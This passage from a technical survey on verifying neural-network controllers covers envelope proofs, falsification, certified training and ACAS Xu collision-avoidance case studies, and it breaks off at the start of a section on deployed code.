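3. It runs an ordinary verifier on each region. Where the verifier finds a possible violation, it returns the surrounding set of states in which every ReLU stays on the same side of zero.
4. It checks that set against the original curved condition with an SMT solver. The network is a single linear function there, so the solver has to handle only a few variables.

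The second step keeps the verifier from reanalysing the same states for every forbidden command. For one collision-avoidance network, a simple expansion of the conditions could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries. The last step removes false alarms caused by the straight lines, so for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, the algorithm always reaches a definite verdict given enough time.

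### Which networks passed

Teuber and colleagues tried three systems. The times are for the whole range of states, except where the table gives a restriction.

| Case | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, first network | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 87 s |
| Cruise control, after retraining | Safe except at distances below 0.08 | 124 s |
| Airship avoiding obstacles in wind | Possibly unsafe in large parts of the range | 4.1 h |
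| VerticalCAS, after "do not climb" or "do not descend" | Safe if the other aircraft flies level | About 20 minutes each |
| VerticalCAS, after six other advisories | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |

The cruise-control network has four layers of 64 neurons. It controls a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. The controlled car can brake and accelerate at 100, which in metres and seconds would be about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the case tests the method but does not model a realistic car. Two rounds of extra training, with some runs starting in the unsafe regions, removed almost all the violations. A backup brake would have to handle the remaining cases, at distances below 0.08.

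Teuber and colleagues also tried four closed-loop tools on the cruise-control problem. On 0.009% of the states, NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR returned "unknown". Six general-purpose solvers given the complete query ran out of memory, exceeded 12 hours or stopped without an answer. The closed-loop tools were versions from 2022 or 2023. Newer versions would probably do better, but they would still prove safety only up to a time limit.

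The airship did not crash under the network's control in a test of 30,000 time steps, but the search found 72 regions with confirmed violations. The wind in training and testing was uniformly random, so the sequences of gusts that turn the network's mistakes into crashes almost never occurred.

VerticalCAS has one network for each previous advisory, and the networks in this study have six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues checked them against the envelope from an earlier proof about aircraft collision avoidance, covering relative heights up to 8,000 feet and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the paths cross. In one counterexample, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises the pilot to descend at that rate, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. For the six unsafe networks, the tool found between about 5,000 and 49,000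 regions with violations. A partial search of cases where the other aircraft climbs or descends found collisions even for the two networks that had passed.

The check ignores the output "clear of conflict", so a network that gives this output when it should warn the pilot would pass. The check also covers every state in the invariant, including states that the network's own earlier advice might never produce. In the braking example, a network that always keeps at least 100 metres away would fail the check if it commanded acceleration at a gap of 41 metres and 20 m/s, even though it never reaches that state. Forward analysis from a given starting set could still prove such a network safe.

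### A neural car on a motorway

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a car in a single lane, using a published case study with its own written specification and simulator. The other car may accelerate or brake at any moment within its limits, and the strength of the network car's brakes may vary. When the network car is behind, the rule compares where the two cars would stop, assuming the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The allowance for the time until the next decision is again (1 + A/B)(AT²/2 + Tv). The prover takes about 15 seconds to check this part of the proof, which expands into about 21,000 elementary steps.

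The simulator did not match the specification, in which "brake" always slows the car. In the simulator's supplied configuration, the command lowers a target speed by 5, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 speeds up towards 15 when the network chooses "brake". Prebet and colleagues therefore trained new networks that command braking, coasting or accelerating directly.

Both networks failed. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 regions with violations in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop. The simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had little opportunity to learn how to respond.

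The second network, which had only two layers of 16 neurons, was trained with frequent emergency stops. It then drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without crashing. The verifier still found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations from those regions produced 8,713 crashes behind a braking car. The second network wasn't necessarily worse than the first despite this larger number, because its check also included traffic with up to five cars.

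In a few of these simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully from the start, which the proof rules out. The simulator's Euler approximation caused these crashes, which disappeared with smaller time steps. The proof uses the exact equations of motion, so comparing the simulations with it exposed errors in the simulator as well as in the networks.

### Starting from the network instead

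Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, also analyze the network and the plant separately, but they check one particular network instead of deriving a rule for all controllers. The user proposes a set of states, and the tool checks that the closed loop never leaves it. The tool divides the set into boxes. For each box, a network verifier bounds the network's commands, and an SMT solver checks that the plant stays in the set under any command within those bounds. If the check fails, the tool splits the box.

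In the two-neuron loop, the set from −1 to 1 needs four boxes. For x between 0.5 and 1, the network returns a command between −1 and −0.5, so the next state lies between −0.4 and 0.7. For x between 0 and 0.5, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.6, and the negative half is symmetric. Zhou and Tripakis call the list of boxes and command ranges a bridge. Retraining requires a new bridge because a bridge describes what one network does, unlike an envelope, which describes what any controller may do.

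They tested the method on an object moving through a two-dimensional maze, with networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. Every check finished in under six seconds. Seventeen of the 18 networks passed, and the tool proved that the other could leave the proposed set. Giving the whole problem to the SMT solver at once took more than an hour for every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. The plant is very simple, though. Its state is a position, and each step adds a multiple of the network's output to it. The method also works only in discrete time.

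### What the method costs

An envelope proof has no time limit and adds no error from step to step, but someone has to find the envelope and its invariant, which may be too hard for some plants. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a drone whose equations of motion are too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools. The researchers replaced their original goal with two simpler ones, one that left out the overall motion and one that had a time limit.

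The envelope must also be permissive enough for a learned controller to stay within it. For a car that never exceeds 30 m/s, the rule "never accelerate with a gap below 95 metres" is easy to prove safe. But at 10 m/s a gap of 11.4 metres is enough, so a network that drives sensibly in slow traffic would constantly break this rule. A more permissive envelope usually has more cases and squared terms, which make it harder to prove safe and harder to check the network against.

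One way to save expert work is to compute the envelope numerically. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses a reachability tool to find a set of states from which some command always keeps the plant safe and returns it to the set by the next control step. KeYmaera X then checks the result, so errors in the numerical tool cannot produce a false proof. The two examples, a moving mass and a jet engine, have only two state variables each. In both, the researchers checked by eye that one set lay inside another, although they also give a rule for proving this formally.

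AI has reduced the cost of the proofs much further. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 write proof scripts for KeYmaera X. When a script fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. It proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation could solve, for less than $16 each. One of them, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days to prove, and GPT-5 did it in under an hour for about $7. KeYmaera X checks every script, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false theorem.

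The same researchers also had GPT-5 find the envelopes, given a model of the plant and a description in words of the desired strategy. It succeeded on four of the five problems, including a train with air brakes, within a budget of $10 per problem.

None of the five problems includes a neural network, so easier envelope proofs do not reduce the work of checking a network against the envelope. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU neurons, and exhaustive searches took hours. They think the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that stay safe indefinitely.

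## What to do when the proof fails

A proof can fail because the network is bad, because the model or the requirement is wrong, or because the tool's bounds are too loose to prove a property that holds. Retraining helps with only some of these problems, and it takes the most work because the engineer then has to repeat every earlier test and proof. It is therefore worth finding the cause before retraining.

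### After "falsified"

The engineer should first replay the counterexample, including any disturbances, in a separate simulator with smaller time steps. If the violation disappears, numerical error caused it, as with the simulated car crashes caused by Euler approximation. If it persists, the engineer has to check that the model's timing and starting states match the machine's. For instance, immrax's pendulum counterexample is correct for continuous feedback but does not apply to sample-and-hold control.

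Trying other commands from the same state helps to show whether the network is at fault. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1, and the two-neuron loop can only apply commands between −0.1 and 0.1. From x = 0.6, the state passes 1 after nine steps. The network already applies the strongest possible command at every step, so no other network would do better. The engineer needs a stronger motor or a smaller starting set. Now suppose the commands have no limit, but the network's output weights are tripled. The state jumps from 1 to −1.8. Retraining makes sense in this case because a better command was available: −1 would have taken the state to 0.2. On a larger plant nobody can try every command, but an emergency action such as full braking is often a good test.

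Some counterexamples are real but harmless, such as the VerticalCAS runs in which the aircraft are too close in height long before their paths cross. The requirement may then need correcting. The engineer should be able to justify the new version without referring to the network, since it is easy to weaken a requirement until the network passes.

### After "unknown"

Simulations can suggest whether the proof failed because the bounds are loose or because the property is false, especially if the engineer records the margin of each run, not only whether it passed. The margin, which researchers call robustness, is the smallest distance between the run and the limit, and it is negative if the run breaks the requirement.

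If the margins stay large while the computed set keeps growing, the bounds are probably loose. The docking spacecraft looks like an example. If the margins shrink towards one corner of the starting set, that corner may contain a violation. The table shows this for the two-neuron loop with capped commands, where x starts between 0 and 0.52 and must stay below 1 for 20 steps.

| Starting state | Largest x in 20 steps | Margin |
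|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.505 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.515 | 1.08 | −0.08 |

Only starting states above 0.513 fail. They make up 1.3% of the range, so 50 random runs have about an even chance of missing them all. The margins, however, clearly indicate that the problem is at the upper end of the range.

The corners of the starting set are a good place to look first for a counterexample, because checking them takes little computation. In the results of Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach's counterexamples for the airplane and the double pendulum both start at a corner. The airplane has six uncertain starting variables, so its starting set has only 64 corners. Passing at every corner doesn't prove that the property holds, since a violation can also start in the interior.

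### Searching harder for a counterexample

Falsification tools search for the run with the smallest margin. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, simulated annealing. It starts from a random input, changes it slightly and runs the loop again. If the margin falls, the method keeps the change. If the margin rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls during the search. When T = 0.1, it accepts a rise of 0.05 with probability 61%, but when T = 0.01, the probability is only 0.7%. The search can therefore escape a local minimum early on.

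Synthify searches for violations using one or a few linear controllers that imitate the network and run faster. When a requirement has several parts, such as limits on both a car's heading and its distance from the centre line, a search on the combined requirement tends to find the same easy violation repeatedly. Synthify therefore works on one part at a time, usually the most promising one and sometimes a random one. On eight systems, its success rate was 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, an established tool, and it found a single violation 12.8 times as fast. The gain from imitation is probably lower for small networks, which already run quickly.

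Some plants are slow or expensive to run. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) presents a method that learns a model of the system from experiments and computes an input that should break the requirement. The method then tries this input on the actual system and accepts the counterexample only if that system fails too.

When the equations and the network are both available, the tool can follow gradients, but these can vanish where an activation such as tanh flattens out. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) therefore also uses particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradients, and a second network trained to generate violating states. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifAI, which looks for unfamiliar behaviour. It chooses inputs using measures of how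 much of the network's behaviour the tests have covered, then searches near each input for a lower margin.

### Remedies that keep the network

If the search finds nothing, the next easiest step is to split the starting set. The tool checks each piece separately, so splitting also shows which parts of the set are hard to prove. In the example with capped commands, a tool with reasonably tight bounds can eventually prove every piece that lies clearly below 0.513, and the unproved pieces surround the violation.

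Splitting can't make up for a poor method, though. In the original two-neuron loop, interval arithmetic widens even the smallest set by a factor of 2.2 at every step. Keeping the computed set between −1 and 1 for ten steps therefore takes about 2,700 pieces, and each further step multiplies that number by 2.2. Linear relaxation needs no splitting here. If the number of pieces rises steeply with the number of control steps, the engineer should change the set representation or the tool.

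Changing a sound tool's settings cannot produce a false proof, because the settings affect only the tightness of the bounds and the computing time. JuliaReach's developers chose settings separately for each competition case, with error tolerances from 0.000000001 to 0.5. Another tool is also worth trying, since two tools proved the double pendulum case that CORA left unresolved.

The engineer can also prove less, for example by reducing the starting set or the time horizon. For Lyapunov proofs, Yang and colleagues automate this with bisection. Take the loop with capped commands again, with V = x² and a required fall of 1% a step. The tool first tries to certify the states where V is below 0.3, and fails. It halves the level to 0.15 and succeeds, then keeps testing the midpoint between the highest level that passed and the lowest that failed:

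| Level tried | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.244 | 0.234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

After six attempts, the tool knows that the largest provable level is between 0.234 and 0.244.

Researchers must say when they have proved only a reduced claim, and reporting practice varies. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor and docking spacecraft cases for smaller starting sets, but its results table lists both as "unknown". CORA's table lists its reduced cart-and-pole case as verified, with an asterisk. Anyone who just counts the verified cases will overestimate CORA relative to JuliaReach.

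### Training on counterexamples

When only retraining is left, the most common approach is a loop:

1. Search for states that violate the conditions, usually by following gradients from many random states.
2. Add these states to a stored list.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the total violation over the whole list.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing new, then run the verifier.

Suppose the two-neuron network has output weights of −a and a, so that u = −ax, and training starts at a = 3. The state x must stay between −1 and 1. The search finds that x = 1 leads to −1.8. Training lowers a to 2.2, where x = 1 leads to −1, and then stops because no violation is left.

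The resulting controller is correct but hard to prove correct. Linear relaxation with slopes of 0.5 bounds the size of the next state by

|1.2 − a| + 0.5a

which is 2.1 at a = 2.2, more than twice the limit. Stopping at the last violation leaves no room for over-approximation.

A network can be hard to bound even when it has plenty of margin. Suppose an engineer adds two neurons to the original network, one contributing 2ReLU(x) to the command and the other −2ReLU(x). They cancel, so the command is unchanged in every state. But the relaxation encloses each neuron separately, so the bound on the next state rises from ±0.7 to ±1.7. Training on counterexamples would not remove the extra neurons, because the network has no counterexamples. Yang and colleagues penalize the size of all weights, which would shrink the extra neurons' weights, but this makes the network easier to bound only indirectly.

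*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in adversarial training, a related method that searches for harmful perturbations and applies them to the network's input during training. Networks trained this way did better against the attacks used in training, but their guaranteed worst-case bounds were no better than those of ordinary networks.

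Training on counterexamples also needs a good starting point. For the cart and pole and a planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues tried skipping their first training stage. None of the controllers then passed even a test with sampled runs, because counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them. With the first stage included, every controller passed that test.

### Training on computed bounds

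Certified training minimises the bound that the verifier will later compute. Training can follow the bound's gradient because the bound is a formula in the weights. In the example with u = −ax, the bound is 3.3 at a = 3. Training lowers a past 2.2, where the last violation disappears, to about 1.47, where the bound reaches 1. The proof then succeeds without any splitting.

On a real plant, a single bound over the whole region is far too loose to be useful. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues solve this problem in their method CT-BaB, short for certified training with branch and bound, by splitting the region during training:

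1. Cut the region into a grid of boxes.
2. Compute a bound on the violation in each box, and adjust the weights to lower the bounds that are above zero.
3. After each pass through the boxes, halve every box that is still unproved, along the dimension that lowers the training loss most.
4. When training ends, give all the boxes to α,β-CROWN, which splits the unproved ones further.

The training loss includes two smaller terms. One penalises violations found by a gradient search. The other keeps the certified region from shrinking to almost nothing, and applies whenever too few random states lie in the region. A mistake in training can't produce a false proof, because α,β-CROWN checks the final networks.

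The hardest test was the planar quadrotor that holds its height using lidar measurements. Training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with 20.4 million, 94% of which were already proved. The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues on this system.

| | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Verification | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
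| Total | 9.0 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Volume of certified region | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Shi and colleagues report verification 11 times as fast and a region 164 times as large. The speed depends on reusing the boxes from training. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole region instead, it did not finish within 12 hours, although the region was also much larger than in the earlier work.

The quadrotor whose controller receives the full state gives clearer evidence that the network itself became easier to verify. Verification took 1.1 hours with the older method and 144 seconds with CT-BaB, or 49 seconds when CT-BaB reused boxes. But training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time was slightly longer. Certified training saves time overall only when verification is the bottleneck, although the larger region may justify the extra time.

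CT-BaB does not always succeed. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CT-BaB, ran it five times on each of several systems. It succeeded four times on the planar quadrotor with full state feedback but only once on the cart and pole.

Researchers have tried other ways to bring verification into training. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) computes the reachable set of the current controller during training and uses it to guide the next change. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* instead uses networks whose construction limits how quickly their output can change. It then uses explicit bounds on the networks' second and third derivatives to speed up branch and bound.

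### One task, two ways of training

The navigation case in the ARCH-COMP competition comes closest to a controlled comparison of training methods. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be in a box around the origin after six seconds, without touching a square obstacle on the way. It is controlled by either of two networks with the same layers, which update its commands every 0.2 seconds. One network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other was trained on sets.

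Set-based training replaces each state with a small box around it and computes a zonotope that contains every command the network could return for that box. The training loss penalises the width of the zonotope as well as poor control. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the approach for networks in isolation, to make the output sets small enough for fast methods to verify.

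| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | No result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA's developers also developed the training method, and both CORA and the method use zonotopes, which may partly explain CORA's 180-fold speedup. But the set-trained network was also easier for the other tools to verify. Wendl and colleagues report a similar pattern with NNV, which could not verify the ordinary controller but verified the set-trained one in 32 minutes. The competition includes only one network of each kind, so its results don't show how much these times vary between training runs.

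### What the controller gives up

Both navigation controllers reach the goal on time, so training on sets did not keep the robot from doing its task. Wendl and colleagues found that such training can worsen performance on other tasks. Of the controllers they tested on a quadrotor that only moves up and down, the most robust one climbed to its target height more slowly than the others. When measurement errors were small or absent, such cautious controllers could perform worse than ordinary ones. With larger errors, their guaranteed worst-case performance was better, and the researchers could verify set-trained controllers for errors up to nine times as large as they could for ordinary ones.

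The two-neuron loop shows why penalizing variation in the commands makes a controller cautious. If the measured state can be off by ±d, the command u = −ax varies by ±ad, so the penalty reduces a. Lowering a from 1 to 0.5 halves the variation, but with exact measurements, a state that starts at 1 then takes 13 steps instead of three to get within 0.01 of zero. Below a = 0.2, the loop no longer settles.

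A steadier command can come with a larger reachable set. With measurement errors of up to d, the state can end up as far as 1.25d from zero at a = 1 but 1.67d at a = 0.5, because the weaker controller corrects the plant's own growth more slowly. The penalty weight therefore needs tuning based on how the whole loop behaves.

Wendl and colleagues offer two versions of their method. The faster one penalises only the spread of the commands, and on three tasks it took 58% to 85% longer than ordinary training. The other also penalises the spread in predicted reward and takes four to five times as long as ordinary training. Adjusting the balance between the two penalties recovered much of the performance at small errors while keeping most of the robustness.

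Shi and colleagues compare CT-BaB with earlier methods mainly by region size and computing time, neither of which measures how fast the loop settles or how much energy it uses. An engineer who retrains a controller to get a proof should therefore run the old and new versions on the same tasks and report any differences in settling time and energy use alongside the proof result.

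## Aircraft collision avoidance: a case worked through

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained small neural networks to imitate it, and these networks became one of the most widely used test cases in verification. By 2026, tools could settle every standard question about a single run of a network, but aircraft that follow the networks' advice can still collide.

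### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modelled an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. From this model they computed a table of the cost of every advisory in every encounter state on a grid. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. The complete table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Leaving out entries that barely differ from their neighbours reduces it to about 2 gigabytes, which is still more than the 512 megabytes of memory that *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives for a current flight management computer.

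In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues replaced the reduced table with 45 networks. The table holds about 600 million numbers, while the networks together have about 600,000 weights and biases. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network runs. Once a second, the selected network returns a score, where lower is better, for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn), weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and strong left or right (3 degrees per second).

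The networks are an early prototype and a research benchmark. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), the operational system relies on certified tables, so a fault in the networks is not a fault in that system.

The networks copy the tables least accurately in states that call for a turn, which is where accuracy matters most. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks returned the same advisory in 92% to 99% of the states where the tables call for no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of the states where the tables call for one. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as a weak turn instead of a strong one. Others may arise because the networks were trained on an early version of the tables.

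### Properties of a single advisory

*Reluplex* (2017) used the networks as its case study, and its ten open-loop properties became a standard benchmark. Property 3 requires a network not to return "clear of conflict" when all of the following hold:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- It is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

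This property does not ensure safety, because no advisory can prevent a near collision if the two aircraft are at the same altitude. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, even a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet, and a near collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally. A network that always commands a strong left turn would satisfy the property.

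Other properties have different weaknesses. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues list all ten properties with their exact ranges in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. They point out that property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, a number that comes from the design of the networks rather than the encounter.

The 186 ACAS Xu statements checked in VNN-COMP come from applying properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. Ladner and colleagues report that 47 of them are false. Even if all 186 were true, they would not show that aircraft stay apart. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "sanity checks". Each concerns one advisory, while an encounter can involve more than 150.

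### Rounding the state and searching backwards

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. Their assumptions favour the system. Sensors are exact, the advised aircraft obeys every advisory immediately and precisely, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart. The advised aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200. A collision under these assumptions is strong evidence against the networks, because neither sensor error nor a slow response can have caused it, though a proof of safety would support only a weak claim about real traffic.

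Bak and Tran also changed the controller slightly by adding a step that rounds the state to a grid before the network runs. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advisory, so one run of the network covers the whole cell.

The two-neuron loop shows why this helps. With cells 0.5 wide, the controller treats every x between 0.5 and 1 as 0.75 and returns −0.75. The next state is 1.2x − 0.75, which exceeds 1.5 only if x is above 1.875, outside the cell. The same check on the other five cells between −1.5 and 1.5 finds no state that leads above 1.5, and by symmetry none leads below −1.5. Six runs of the network therefore prove that x stays within these limits.

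For the aircraft, the first grid had spacings of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. The search has five steps:

1. Cover all near collisions with small pieces. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can be at the origin, flying east. The circle around it needs four position cells, the two speeds need 11 and 12 cells, and the heading needs 240. There are also five possible last advisories and two kinds of encounter, one at constant equal altitude and one in which the aircraft are losing vertical separation. The product is 1,267,200 pieces.
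2. Move a piece back by one second. While the turn rate is constant, the equations are linear in the positions and velocities, so the tool can compute the earlier states exactly.
3. Run the network on every grid cell that these earlier states touch, once for each advisory that might have come before. Keep the cells where the network returns the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the piece is safe. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a path from a permitted start to a near collision.
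5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the near collision disappears, halve one of the grid spacings and search again.

The refinement ends with either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample in the original one. A proof does not carry over to the unrounded networks, so an engineer can rely on it only if the aircraft's software includes the rounding step.

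### The collisions

The first grid already led to near collisions that also occurred in the replay. Bak and Tran describe four encounters from their searches:

- A slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the two still collide.
- An intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from its path. The networks turn the aircraft back into the path.
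- The aircraft flies at 964 feet per second, and the encounter starts 75 seconds before the two lose vertical separation.
- The intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. The encounter lasts 159 seconds, and the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision.

For the slow aircraft, Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that the turn can start earlier. But a head-on intruder takes at least 45 seconds to cover the existing range. In 30 seconds of a strong turn, an aircraft flying at 100 feet per second moves about 1,900 feet sideways. Better advisories could therefore prevent the collision without a longer range, at least in head-on encounters.

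The late switch in the 159-second encounter happens as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, where the angle that describes its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. A tiny change in relative position then produces the largest possible change in that input to the networks. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the collision. Networks that took the intruder's position as x and y coordinates would not have this jump.

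After these failures, Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With grid spacings of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million pieces and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and refining the grid led them to the collision at 964.

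The proved range has little practical use. A speed of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, roughly the speed of sound at an airliner's cruising altitude, and most unmanned aircraft fly far slower. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot circle between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets would cover the motion between checks, but they did not do this.

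### Why the network's size hardly matters

The search only runs the network, without analysing its layers, so a network with ten times as many neurons would take longer to run but would not add on-off combinations to check or loosen any bounds. The method would work equally well with sigmoids or with a controller that is not a neural network.

The amount of computation depends instead on the number of grid cells. Starting from collisions keeps this number low, because the intruder must be within 500 feet at the moment of collision. A second intruder could be anywhere within range, with any heading and speed, so including one would multiply the number of starting pieces by more than 100 million at the first grid's spacing. Using a camera image as input would increase the number far more, since even 100 black-or-white pixels can form 2^100 different images.

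Enumeration can take much less computation than the method Julian and Kochenderfer used earlier. They analysed HorizontalCAS, a simpler research model with 40 networks of 125 neurons each, at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. They divided the states into 74.1 million cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell, which took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran proved their larger networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute on their server, or roughly two processor-hours. The results are not equivalent, because Julian and Kochenderfer's proof applies to the networks without rounding.

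The HorizontalCAS proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet when both aircraft turned exactly as expected, but failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the penalty for alerting and retrained the networks. The new networks tolerated variations of 0.2 degrees per second but alerted more often. The method also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because over-approximation placed the intruder closer than it could really get.

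### Proofs from small starting sets

Before these collisions came to light, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, including Bak and Tran, had proved safety for particular encounters. They defined ten, including a head-on approach and a chase from behind, and traced each forward in time with two tools, NNV and nnenum. With NNV, they let the aircraft's starting position vary by 100 feet either way along two axes, or along only one axis in one case. With nnenum, they let it vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 along the other. They proved all ten encounters safe with both tools.

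These proofs are consistent with the later collisions because they cover only exact values for both speeds and the intruder's heading, the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude, and a controller that runs every two seconds instead of every second. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) also studied the 45 networks, but with fixed speeds.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed eight test cases with progressively larger starting sets. The smallest varies only the intruder's starting position, and the largest also varies its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Tools can use either of two aircraft models. One moves at constant speed and turns at exactly the commanded rate. The other simulates an F-16 fighter, which takes time to bank before it turns, using 16 state variables per aircraft. The tests can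 also include position errors of 100 feet, slightly inaccurate turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second.

Sheikhi and Bak considered full verification of the largest case out of reach for the tools of the time. But simulations have already shown that the correct verdict for these networks is "falsified". In a million simulations of this case with the simpler aircraft model, equal altitudes and an intruder flying straight, eight ended in a near collision. When the intruder turned steadily throughout, between 411 and 599 did. A proof would therefore need different networks or a smaller range of encounters.

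### Reproducing the table exactly

Some recent work aims to remove the networks' errors instead of proving that they are harmless. Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a small table of corrections, which they call a safety net. The software looks up the current state in this table and runs the network only if it finds no entry. The researchers tested every grid point of HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart and stored a correction wherever the network was wrong. The combined system therefore matches the original table at every grid point. It is almost a thousand times smaller than that table for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one. The check does not cover states between grid points, whereas an earlier version verified whole boxes of states.

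Boniol and colleagues store the tables' decisions in binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. Each diagram reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, and parts that repeat are stored only once. The five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes, compared with 4.7 gigabytes for the tables and 2.5 megabytes for the networks. On a desktop computer, the diagrams were faster on average than the networks. They save space partly by leaving out the costs, which the system needs when it has to avoid several intruders at once. For a single intruder, the diagrams remove much of the original reason for using networks.

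### Choosing the property

A network that matches the table perfectly also reproduces any mistakes in it that lead to collisions, while one that differs from the table may still keep the aircraft apart. Bak and Tran's search only needs to run the controller, so it could check for collisions directly and would also work on a table.

Open-loop properties are not a reliable standard for the tables either. Boniol and colleagues checked all ten properties on the tables and report that properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 fail for some previous advisories, but these results do not show that the tables are unsafe. Properties 5 and 7 originally applied only when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the tables satisfy them in that case. Properties 1 and 2 concern costs, which the diagrams do not contain, so the check must have used a different statement of them.

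A closed-loop requirement can also be impossible to meet. If the intruder is faster and keeps turning towards the aircraft, no controller can guarantee separation, so the requirement has to limit how the intruder may manoeuvre. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight, which is a strict limit but makes a failure easy to interpret. The same issue arises in the vertical system, where Teuber and colleagues found most of the networks unsafe even when the intruder flew level.

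The requirement "no near collisions" does not distinguish between near collisions the system fails to prevent and those it causes, which matters to anyone deciding whether to install it. Designers usually compare the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure while causing some collisions that would not have happened otherwise, as in the encounter where the networks turn an aircraft back into the intruder's path. A separate requirement could rule this out by stating that two aircraft that would pass safely without advisories must also pass safely with them. Under Bak and Tran's assumptions, it is easy to check whether a counterexample violates this requirement, because both aircraft fly straight without advisories.

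## From the proved network to the code that runs

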